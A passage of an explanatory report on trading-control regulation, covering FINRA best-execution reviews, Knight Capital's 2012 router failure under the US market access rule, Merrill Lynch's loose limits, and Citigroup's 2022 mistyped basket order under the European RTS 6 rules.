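The executing firm has its own duty to the same customers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-23* (2021) applies this duty to wholesalers that pay for orders. It also bars the broker and the wholesaler from negotiating a deal that gives customers less price improvement than they would have had without the payment. A narrow exception covers a firm that has only posted a quote when another broker trades against it, since nobody has asked that firm to look after the order. The customer's broker doesn't have to look for a better market if the customer tells it, unprompted, to use a particular one.

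The small broker probably remains responsible because nobody else in the chain both answers to the customer and can move the orders elsewhere. The executing firm has little reason to report that a rival would do better. This second check is weaker if the small broker reads only the statistics that the executing firm supplies, because it will miss any error in the underlying data, much as two checks that rely on the same AI model can miss the same mistakes. The small broker can at least ask whether the figures cover its own customers' orders, since results pooled across all of the executing firm's clients could look good while one broker's limit orders do badly.

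### Orders the broker fills itself

A broker may also internalize an order, filling it from its own inventory. The broker is then the counterparty as well as the customer's agent. If it sells the customer 100 shares at $10.02 when they were available at another venue for $10.01, it gains a dollar at the customer's expense.

FINRA requires a firm to review execution quality order by order for every order it decides to execute internally. Periodic review covers only the initial decision whether to route an order, and the orders that leave the firm. An outside venue's poor prices usually show up in its averages, but a firm that trades against its own customers could treat most of them well and take a little extra from the rest without changing its average much. The check should also take little effort, since the firm set the price itself and can record what the market was quoting at the time.

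The requirement to review orders filled in-house one by one rests on FINRA's guidance more than on Rule 5310 itself. The rule lists firms that internalize orders among those that must do periodic reviews "if" they don't review order by order, which suggests they have a choice. FINRA's notices remove that choice for the orders a firm fills in-house. Large orders can also need individual attention, wherever the broker sends them, because filling them takes more judgment about timing.

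Order-by-order review in this sense differs from per-action review because software can do it, it can take place after the trade, and nobody expects a person to approve each order.

### What regulators found when they looked

The best-known case is the SEC's December 2020 order against Robinhood, which offered commission-free trading and earned much of its revenue from wholesalers' payments. Brokers typically kept about one-fifth of what a wholesaler was willing to give up and passed the rest to customers as better prices. Robinhood negotiated to keep about four-fifths. The SEC found that Robinhood had not taken appropriate steps to assess whether these higher payments were worsening its customers' prices, and had misled customers about the payments and the quality of its executions. The SEC calculated that customers lost $34.1 million, even after accounting for the commissions they saved.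 Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Other firms held reviews from which they could not have learned much. Folio Investments' committee met every quarter, as the rule requires, but GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2026/6* (2026) reports that it looked only at data from venues the firm already used. In the example above, that committee would never have seen data from Venue B. InnReg's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Inadequate Execution Quality Reviews and Supervisory Failures* (2024) describes FINRA's action against a broker whose reviews fell short from January 2014 to 2023. The firm's written procedures did not set out how to conduct the reviews or which statistics to use. In July 2026 Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle similar claims about its customers' stock orders, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution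 Rule Compliance*.

The most recent case is Webull, a trading app. CNA's *Webull fined $4.2 million over compliance failures, FINRA says* reported the fine on November 5, 2026, which also covers failures to prevent money laundering and identity theft. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026) describes the best-execution findings. From at least February 2020 to May 2025, the firm either didn't examine competing venues or collected the data without analyzing it adequately. At times it didn't assess waiting limit orders, although they made up 60 to 70 percent of its orders in some periods. Webull neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it agreed to have an independent consultant review its best-execution program.

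These failures lasted about nine years, or some 36 quarterly reviews, in the case that InnReg describes, and more than five years at Webull. A missing or empty review causes no visible accident, and customers can't tell that they might have got a better price, so hardly anyone complains. Periodic review seems to work only if an outsider regularly examines the reviews.

### What an average can hide

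Even a competent review can miss a loss to some customers. Suppose the broker in the example breaks down its market orders by size. Orders of 500 shares or more account for 800,000 of the 2 million shares. Venue A gives them no improvement but gives smaller orders 2 cents a share, so its average is still 1.2 cents. Venue B gives every order 1 cent. The quarterly comparison favors Venue A by $24,000 to $20,000, but sending small orders to Venue A and large ones to Venue B would have saved customers $32,000. Customers with large orders lose $8,000 a quarter under an arrangement the broker approved in its original review, which did not separate orders by size.

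Something like this happened at Robinhood. According to the SEC's order, the firm's internal analysis in 2019 found that the larger its customers' orders were, the worse they did relative to other brokers' customers. Orders of more than 500 shares lost over $15 on average compared with competitors, and orders of more than 2,000 shares lost over $23. A customer who bought a few shares at a time may well have been better off with Robinhood, because other brokers then charged about $5 in commission.

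The benchmark can also make a venue's prices look better than they are. The official best quote leaves out odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit, usually 100 shares. Suppose the best official offer is $10.02 but someone is publicly offering 50 shares at $10.00. A customer who buys 30 shares at $10.01 appears to have saved a cent a share, but paid a cent more than the lowest public offer. In *Modernizing FINRA's Best Execution Guidance*, a response to a FINRA consultation, Angel (2026), who teaches finance at Georgetown University, argues for a benchmark that includes odd lots and fits the size of each order. Price statistics also omit orders that never trade. A limit order that waits all day and expires has no execution price, so a broker that measures only prices will not notice a problem with it.

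### Whether cheap computation removes the excuse

Regulators accepted periodic review because checking every order cost too much, which is no longer true when software does the checking. If an automatic comparison costs a hundredth of a cent, the average saving of ten cents in the earlier example easily justifies it. FINRA said in 2015 that order-by-order review was "increasingly possible" for a range of orders, and repeated this in 2021. Under the reasoning in *Newton*, brokers should therefore be expected to do more order-by-order review.

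In *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (July 2026), FINRA asks the industry when order-by-order review is now practicable. It also asks whether a smart order router, software that compares venues for each order as it arrives, could count as order-by-order review if it has best-execution logic built in. In *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution* (2026), the law firm Sidley says it thinks this could be a significant shift for firms that internalize orders.

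A broker should not rely on the router's own decisions as the only check on it. A router with an outdated price feed will rate each of its choices as correct, and a router that was never connected to Venue B can't detect that Venue B is better. More computing power also won't reveal how much each wholesaler will improve on the quote. Wholesalers don't announce this in advance, and once one of them has filled an order, nobody can observe what another would have paid for it. The router has to estimate the improvement from past orders, and a periodic review provides a comparison of many such orders.

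The two kinds of check therefore catch different faults. An automatic check of each order can flag a fill worse than the visible quotes and can treat a 2,000-share order differently from a 20-share one. Periodic review can show that the router's estimates are out of date or that the broker should connect to a new venue. FINRA asks whether it should explicitly require periodic review alongside order-by-order review, and the case for doing so seems strong. The work could be largely automatic, with a person examining the exceptions and deciding what to change.

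As of early December 2026, none of this has changed the rule, and the quarterly minimum and the order-by-order requirement for internalized orders both still apply. FINRA's preliminary view is that the text of Rule 5310 remains appropriate and only its guidance may need updating. In the notice, FINRA also asks how brokers use AI in routing, and its position is that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The comment period closed on September 25, 2026. FINRA's October policy agenda lists a forum on October 13 and new guidance in the first quarter of 2027 "and following".

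A larger change may come from the SEC, which in June 2026 proposed to rescind the trade-through rule. The rule requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent them from filling an order at a worse price than the best protected quote on another exchange. It works much like a pre-set limit on each trade, restricting how bad the customer's price can be even when the broker's review is poor. The SEC argues that today's automated markets and the duty of best execution make the rule unnecessary. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that a senior SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. Customers would then depend more on the brokers' own reviews, which FINRA found inadequate at Folio and Webull even with the rule in place.

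## Knight Capital and the US rule on pre-trade limits

Quarterly reviews suit errors that cost customers a cent a share over many months, but they are too slow for failures like Knight Capital's. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at Knight, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks, ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. US rules already required brokers to block erroneous orders automatically before they reached an exchange. Knight had several limits and warnings that morning, but none could stop the router.

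### From a missed server to 4 million trades

The router, called SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other venues. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares traded for each parent order to stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on again.

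In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From July 27 the firm installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

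The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server sent child orders for each flagged parent order and kept sending them after the parent was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. From 212 parent orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

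Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but the account it was in held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

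By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) put the loss at about $10 million a minute. It explained that Knight's buying had pushed up many prices, so the firm apparently lost money when it sold the shares back. A group of firms led by Jefferies rescued Knight, and its shareholders lost 70 percent of their equity, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, a report on remarks by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC.

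In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had cost the firm.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight since July 2011. The SEC adopted it in the release *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), where its main worry was customers who traded under a broker's identifier without sending their orders through the broker's systems. Some brokers applied no checks to these orders, a practice known as naked access. The release gives the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders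 worth $720 million.

The rule therefore requires automatic limits that apply before an order reaches the market. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed either limit. It must count orders sent, because counting only completed trades would let a fast program send far more than the limit before the first trades were confirmed. For strategies in which few orders are filled, the broker may count open orders at less than full value if it has a reasonable model of how many will be.

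Suppose a customer with a $1 million credit limit trades on five exchanges. The broker can cap the customer at $200,000 on each, which ensures that the total never exceeds $1 million even if the five systems don't communicate. But the customer then can't use credit left over on one exchange to trade on another, so some of it goes unused.

The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they duplicate earlier orders. A typical typing error would turn an order for 2,000 shares at $2 into one for 2 shares at $2,000. The broker must check orders either one at a time or together over a short period. Checking them together matters for faults like Knight's, because its trades averaged about 100 shares each and a cap on the size of a single order would not have stopped any of them.

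The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after a trade, but can search for fraud and manipulation later. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. European rules, which come up in the case of Citigroup's mistaken 2022 basket order, also require real-time monitoring.

The SEC set no figures for these limits. It requires controls "reasonably designed" for the broker's business, since a broker for small investors and a broker for high-speed traders need different ones. This flexibility makes sense, but it also means a broker could set a limit that will never block anything.

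### Why the broker must control the limits itself

The rule requires the broker to keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, even when the customer is a hedge fund that deploys its own trading algorithm and probably knows best what the algorithm should do. Only the broker may adjust the checks, and its staff must be able to watch them operate in real time. The broker can buy software for the checks from an independent company, after examining whether it works, but can't rely on software that the customer designed or maintains.

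Several firms objected to this during the consultation. One said that customers' technology could be as effective as anyone else's. Another warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements. The SEC replied that a customer that controlled the checks would in effect be policing itself, and that the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order. A fund with $5 million could not pay for $720 million of mistaken purchases, so the broker would have to, and the broker may have far more to lose than the customer.

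Customers may add stricter limits of their own. This is often sensible, because a fund that never means to hold more than $1 million of a stock can block a $2 million order that its broker would find ordinary. But the broker can't substitute the customer's limit for its own.

Some firms wanted exchanges to check orders, since every order passes through an exchange and all could be treated alike there. The SEC let brokers use tools that exchanges supply but left the brokers responsible for those tools. An exchange can spot an absurd price as easily as a broker can, but it doesn't see what a customer is buying on other exchanges.

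The rule has one narrow exception, for customers that are registered brokers. Suppose a small broker sends its clients' orders through a larger one, which sees them all in a single combined account. The larger broker can't tell whether one client is trading with himself to create a false impression of activity, but the small broker can. The larger broker may therefore hand over, by written contract, checks that depend on knowing the client, such as surveillance for manipulation or blocks on shares that a particular client may not trade. It can't hand over the credit, capital and erroneous-order limits. The National Law Review reports that SEC staff later added that the small broker must not be trading for its own account.

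Even then, the larger broker must investigate the smaller one beforehand and review its work regularly, and it remains responsible for the result. FINRA's rule on delegated best-execution reviews is much the same.

### The controls that Knight lacked and the ones it had not connected

Knight had full control of its checks, but the fault was in its own router, SMARS. Knight checked customers' orders for errors before they reached SMARS. The millions of mistaken orders originated inside SMARS, and Knight had almost no checks on orders leaving it.

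| Control | Its state on August 1, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Second person to check new code | Not required for SMARS |
| Comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Missing |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Missing |
| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Missing |
| Warning e-mails | Sent from 8:01 a.m., but not treated as alerts |
| $2 million limit on the account where the position built up | Set, but not linked to the sending of orders |
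| Screen showing the firm's positions | In use, but showed no limits, gave no alerts and lagged in heavy trading |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5 percent from the best quote | Working, but did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, as all 212 were |

Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady pace, the account passed its $2 million limit in about one second. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of these positions. At that rate, the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. An automatic block at the limit might occasionally have stopped legitimate orders, because the account also held other positions. But one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their profit or loss passed a limit.

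Some of the missing precautions would have cost very little. The SEC found that a double-check of the new code could have prevented the event. If a second technician's review had taken an hour and cost $100, it would have been worth paying for if it had at least a one in 4.6 million chance of preventing a $460 million loss.

Knight had also reviewed its controls several times. In the first assessment, the compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

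The annual certificate didn't help either. Signing it gave the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but it couldn't reveal a gap that nobody had looked for. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake that the chief executive had not noticed. Better wording wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who signed supporting statements all believed that Knight complied.

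### Why closer watching would not have been enough

The formula for the best interval between checks shows how little time a person would have had. Suppose a check costs $50, such a fault begins once in 1,000 trading days, and it loses $10 million a minute. A trading day lasts 390 minutes, so the fault loses $3.9 billion a day, and

T = √(2 × 50 / (0.001 × 3,900,000,000)) ≈ 0.005 trading days

or about two minutes. Knight would have had to pay someone to check the router about 200 times a day, at a cost of roughly $10,000 a day, for a fault that occurs about once in four years. That fault would still run for a minute on average before anyone found it, and lose $10 million.

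The formula also assumes that a fault ends as soon as someone finds it. At Knight, senior staff saw the position at the opening, but most of the 45 minutes went by while others tried to work out the cause. If it takes 44 minutes to stop a fault after finding it, checking every minute instead of every two saves only half a minute on average, or $5 million out of about $450 million.

An automatic stop helps mainly because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Software needs no information about Power Peg or the eighth server to block orders once a position exceeds $2 million. People can also act without a diagnosis if the firm has told them when to disconnect a system first and investigate afterwards. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $200,000, an investigation takes one minute, and a real fault loses $10 million a minute. Shutting down immediately is then cheaper if the chance of a real fault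 is more than 2 percent. Knight's staff had no procedure for shutting down first.

At an SEC meeting after the accident, the industry suggested putting kill switches at the exchanges, as Financial Planning reports. A switch outside the broker doesn't depend on the broker's faulty systems or on staff who are still hoping to repair them.

### Which trades the exchange cancelled

Traders who sold shares to Knight's router at inflated prices profited from the mistake, and Knight wanted many of the trades canceled. Exchanges do cancel some "clearly erroneous" trades, but they had narrowed their rules after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They had canceled only those flash-crash trades that were at least 60 percent away from earlier prices, a threshold they chose after the crash and that traders could not have predicted.

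The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) approved fixed thresholds to replace much of this discretion. The exchange compares each trade with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the suspected error. The threshold depends on the share price and on how many stocks are involved.

| Event | Distance from the reference price at which trades are cancelled |
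|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 stocks, price up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, price above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, price above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks | 30% |

The new rules also made clear that an exchange's special power to cancel trades after a system malfunction covers only malfunctions in its own systems, not faults in a trader's software.

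Knight's error affected far more than 20 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied. The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. According to the exchange's notice, quoted in KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012), it cancelled trades in those six made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices 30 percent or more from the day's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for one of the six, Wizzard Software, as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60.

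Most of the damage came from trades that fell below the threshold for cancellation. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. If only one of these stocks had been affected, an exchange measuring from the opening price would have cancelled the trades furthest from that price. The trades stood because Knight's router made the same error in so many stocks at once.

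The wider threshold for large events protects people who have already acted on their trades, though it seems perverse from Knight's point of view. Someone who sold 1,000 shares to Knight may have bought 1,000 elsewhere a second later to balance the position. If the exchange cancels only the sale, that trader is left with 1,000 unwanted shares. The more trades an error produces, the more traders a cancellation would expose to this problem. Some firms raised the problem in 2010 and suggested that exchanges correct the price and let the trade stand.

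Knight asked the SEC for relief from the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, responded that "by any definition this was an error" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. That isn't quite fair to Knight's request, since some sellers would only have given back a windfall. But others would have suffered real losses, and an exchange can hardly tell the two groups apart in an afternoon.

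These rules give the other side of a trade almost no duty to notice an error. Suppose one trader realizes that a program has gone wrong and sells it Wizzard shares at $4.60, while another suspects nothing and sells at $4.70. The first trader keeps the profit and the second trader's sale is cancelled, because the exchange considers only the price. In agency law, by contrast, a supplier who ignores a suspicious order may be unable to enforce it. That test works poorly on an exchange, where the seller usually doesn't know who is buying and may be another program that trades in a fraction of a second. Investigating every odd price would also cost traders a lot, while Knight could have prevented the problem for almost nothing.

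The rules do leave some losses uncompensated. The SEC noted that some market participants got worse prices because of Knight's trades. An investor who bought Wizzard from a third party at $4.50 that morning overpaid because of Knight's router and got nothing back under the cancellation rules. Since Knight didn't bear these losses, its own losses alone gave it too little reason to take care, which is one argument for requiring limits by law.

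Exchanges now rely less on cancelling erroneous trades and more on preventing them. For most stocks, a system called limit up-limit down sets price bands around recent prices, and trades are not supposed to happen outside them. In September 2022 the SEC approved a permanent rule that limits cancellation reviews on one of Cboe's exchanges during regular trading hours. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* does the same for trades made off the exchanges. During those hours, FINRA generally reviews a trade in a stock with price bands only in special cases, such as when the bands were unavailable or a firm's technical fault produced a trade outside them. If a firm repeated Knight's mistake today, more of its worst trades would probably be blocked and even fewer of the others would be eligible for cancellation.

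### Limits set too high to stop anything

Merrill Lynch had the kinds of limits that Knight lacked. It automatically blocked orders based on the number of shares, total value, price and duplication. Yet the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm blocked only orders above 5 million shares, more than 60 times the daily volume. Some trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate.

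The worst known error came in the last minute of trading on May 17, 2013. ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) recounts that a Merrill trader ordered the sale of 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, worried that part of the order was stuck, and entered another for 150,000 shares with an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The larger order was worth about $36 million. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* reports that most orders in one of the firm's main units were blocked only if they reached $250 million, a limit that would have let both orders through.

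The exchanges cancelled every Anadarko trade at or below $87.56, only about 3 percent under the earlier price. They treated Merrill's mistake much more generously than Knight's because Merrill's involved a single expensive stock.

A lower cap on order size would not have caught all of Merrill's mistakes. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. The price rose 4 percent in less than two seconds. The customer did want 200,000 shares, so catching the error would have required a limit based on how many shares the market can absorb in a few seconds.

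Merrill reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they were working as expected. Like Knight's compliance department, it checked that the controls operated but not whether they would stop a realistic mistake. The firm could have tested this by running its past errors through the limits to see which ones they blocked. It had many errors to test, since it asked the exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014. It could then have run a normal month's orders through the same limits to see how many good orders they would delay.

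Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, and paid six exchanges another $3 million. It did not admit or deny the findings. *Market Access*, FINRA's summary of what its examiners found in 2021, still listed inappropriate capital and credit limits as a problem. It also described firms that let a trading venue set the limits on their bond orders, and some of those firms weren't sure what the limits were.

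The rule still applies in 2026. DFIN (2026), which sells compliance software, described direct and exclusive control in March as a current obligation for brokers.

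## Citigroup's 2022 basket order and the European rules on real-time monitoring

Nobody at Knight approved the orders its router sent. At Citigroup's London broker, by contrast, a trader checked an order on May 2, 2022, dismissed a window full of warnings and confirmed the total. A trading algorithm then started to sell shares on an order more than 3,000 times as large as intended. European rules require people to watch such algorithms live, and Citigroup had two teams for this, but it was the trader who stopped the order, after 14 minutes.

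### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave the bank exposed to a fall in share prices. The trader planned to offset part of that risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, reconstructed what happened next. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the tool that traders could use to build such a basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the bank's order-entry system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At $7,684.40 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion. (The exact product is nearer $446 billion, so the official total probably rests on slightly different prices.)

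The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The feed that supplied this price was down, so the system used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
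| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

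Subtraction leaves $26 billion for the orders still active. The FCA's figure is $24.6 billion, which may be lower because it excludes the $1.4 billion already sold.

Little of the order reached the market because the algorithm spread its sales over the whole day. It still sold about $100 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have passed the intended $58 million in 35 seconds. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million.

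### Hard blocks and warnings

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which stop an order and can't be overridden, and soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. On this desk, the checks most likely to catch a mistyped basket were only soft blocks.

| What the system checked | On May 2, 2022 | Changes by May 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | Warning at $100 million | Hard block added at $4 billion |
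| Value of each stock order | Warning at $50 million, hard block at $2 billion | Hard block cut to $250 million |
| Order size as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Warning at 30% | Hard block added at 95% |
| Number of shares in each order | Hard block at 200 million | None reported |

The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, and the $2 billion hard block was some 12,000 times that amount. The mistaken orders averaged $1.27 billion, and most of them passed.

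Either of the hard blocks that the bank added afterwards would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had already used a hard block on basket value since May 2013, and the London system already applied the 95 percent limit to orders that bypassed the algorithms.

A $4 billion limit is still loose, since it would allow a basket nearly three times as large as everything the algorithm sold that morning. But the client's trade alone gave the bank an exposure of about $1.1 billion, so a much lower limit might often have blocked ordinary business. A firm has to rely on warnings for orders that are neither clearly normal nor clearly absurd.

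### What the trader's approval was worth

After the trader clicked "Execute", a window opened with 711 warnings, more than two for every stock in the basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and brokers, conducted its own investigation, and its *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings that the trader could override. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens, which takes almost seven minutes at ten seconds a screen. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

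The warning about the value of the whole basket, which should have exposed the mistake, was at the bottom of the list. It gave no value because the system lacked the market data to calculate one. Missing data had also distorted the figure that the trader relied on.

The next screen did show the right figures, 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them. Neither regulator explains why someone who meant to sell $58 million confirmed an amount 3,400 times as large. Habit seems the most likely reason. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a warning that turned out to be accurate, and told the bank that traders often saw that window because of problems with data and price limits. Anthropic's testers likewise refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

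The approval provided very little protection here, but a better design might have made it more useful. The number of warnings was itself a strong sign of error, and software could have held any basket with more than, say, 50 of them until a second person looked at it. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, similarly recommends that repeated warnings also alert the staff who monitor trading live. The briefing followed what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics, almost certainly this event.

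It also recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. If the software had asked this trader for the number of units, the trader would probably have typed 58 million again and confirmed the mistake. The trader would also have typed 58 million if asked for the value in dollars, but the software could then have detected that this didn't match the basket's value.

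A person's approval does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a program determines something about the order, such as its timing or price, even when a trader authorizes each order. That seems right for Citigroup's basket. The trader approved it once, but the algorithm chose when to sell and how much at a time, and nobody reviewed those choices.

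### Why the monitoring staff reacted late

Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored the orders that the bank's own traders sent to the algorithms. It was short of staff, and one post had been open for a year although the bank had tried to fill it. Because of planned leave, the desk handed its work at 8:48 that morning to another desk that usually monitored clients' orders.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts appeared within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. Users of the monitoring screen could see that they all came from one trader. The covering desk didn't pass the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They learned of their own firm's part in the fall from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

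The second team watched for disorderly markets in all asset classes. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that the system had suspended for sending messages too fast, so the team did not see most of the basket's value. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen showed a fast-growing bet of $800 million against shares, when it should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on shares rising. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

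Unlike either team, the trader knew the figure should have been $58 million. But even without knowing that, the covering desk could have seen that 284 oversized orders from one person warranted a phone call. If a call had stopped the algorithm after two minutes, the algorithm would have sold about $200 million at its average pace. If losses rose in proportion to sales, the bank would have lost roughly $7 million instead of $48 million.

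Live monitoring can also fail when it depends on the limit it is meant to back up. In May 2021 a fault made Citigroup's order router send an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, more than a million in all. The PRA found that a software bug had switched off the limit on duplicate orders four months before. The monitoring staff noticed nothing because they depended on alerts from that limit. The exchange spotted the problem, and Citigroup stopped the orders 18 minutes later. To back up a limit, monitoring needs another source of information, such as a simple count of the orders leaving the firm.

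### The fines

In May 2024 the FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30 percent discount for settling. Without it, the total would have been about £88.1 million. Unlike Knight's penalty, the fines exceeded the trading loss.

The FCA based its fine on the revenue that desks using the order-entry system had earned since May 2013, when the New York desk got its hard block on baskets. The fine in effect covered the nine years in which the bank lacked a limit it already had elsewhere. The PRA gave weight to earlier warnings to the bank. In August 2020, for example, the bank's own auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were right to override soft blocks. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister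 who advised the PRA.

### What RTS 6 requires

The regulators based the fines on broad duties, such as acting with care and having effective controls. The more detailed duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading. The UK has kept its own version of RTS 6.

Under RTS 6, a firm must block orders whose price, value or volume is out of line, and must limit how many messages it sends. Like the US rule, RTS 6 counts orders as soon as the firm sends them. A firm can let a blocked order through only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorized it. ESMA adds that a block the trading desk can lift on its own isn't a hard block, and that traders shouldn't be able to get around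 a hard block by splitting an order.

The trader in charge must monitor the algorithms in real time, and so must either the risk management function or an independent control function. The second monitor can't report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough for this role, and an IT department lacks the necessary authority.

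The European rules require alerts within five seconds of the event, but the firm only has to act on them "as soon as possible". At Citigroup, the software raised the alarm almost immediately and the delay came afterwards, so a stricter deadline for alerts would have made no difference.

A firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once and to identify which trader, algorithm or client is responsible for each. The ability to cancel orders is of limited use if the people monitoring them don't realize they are their own firm's, as happened on the covering desk.

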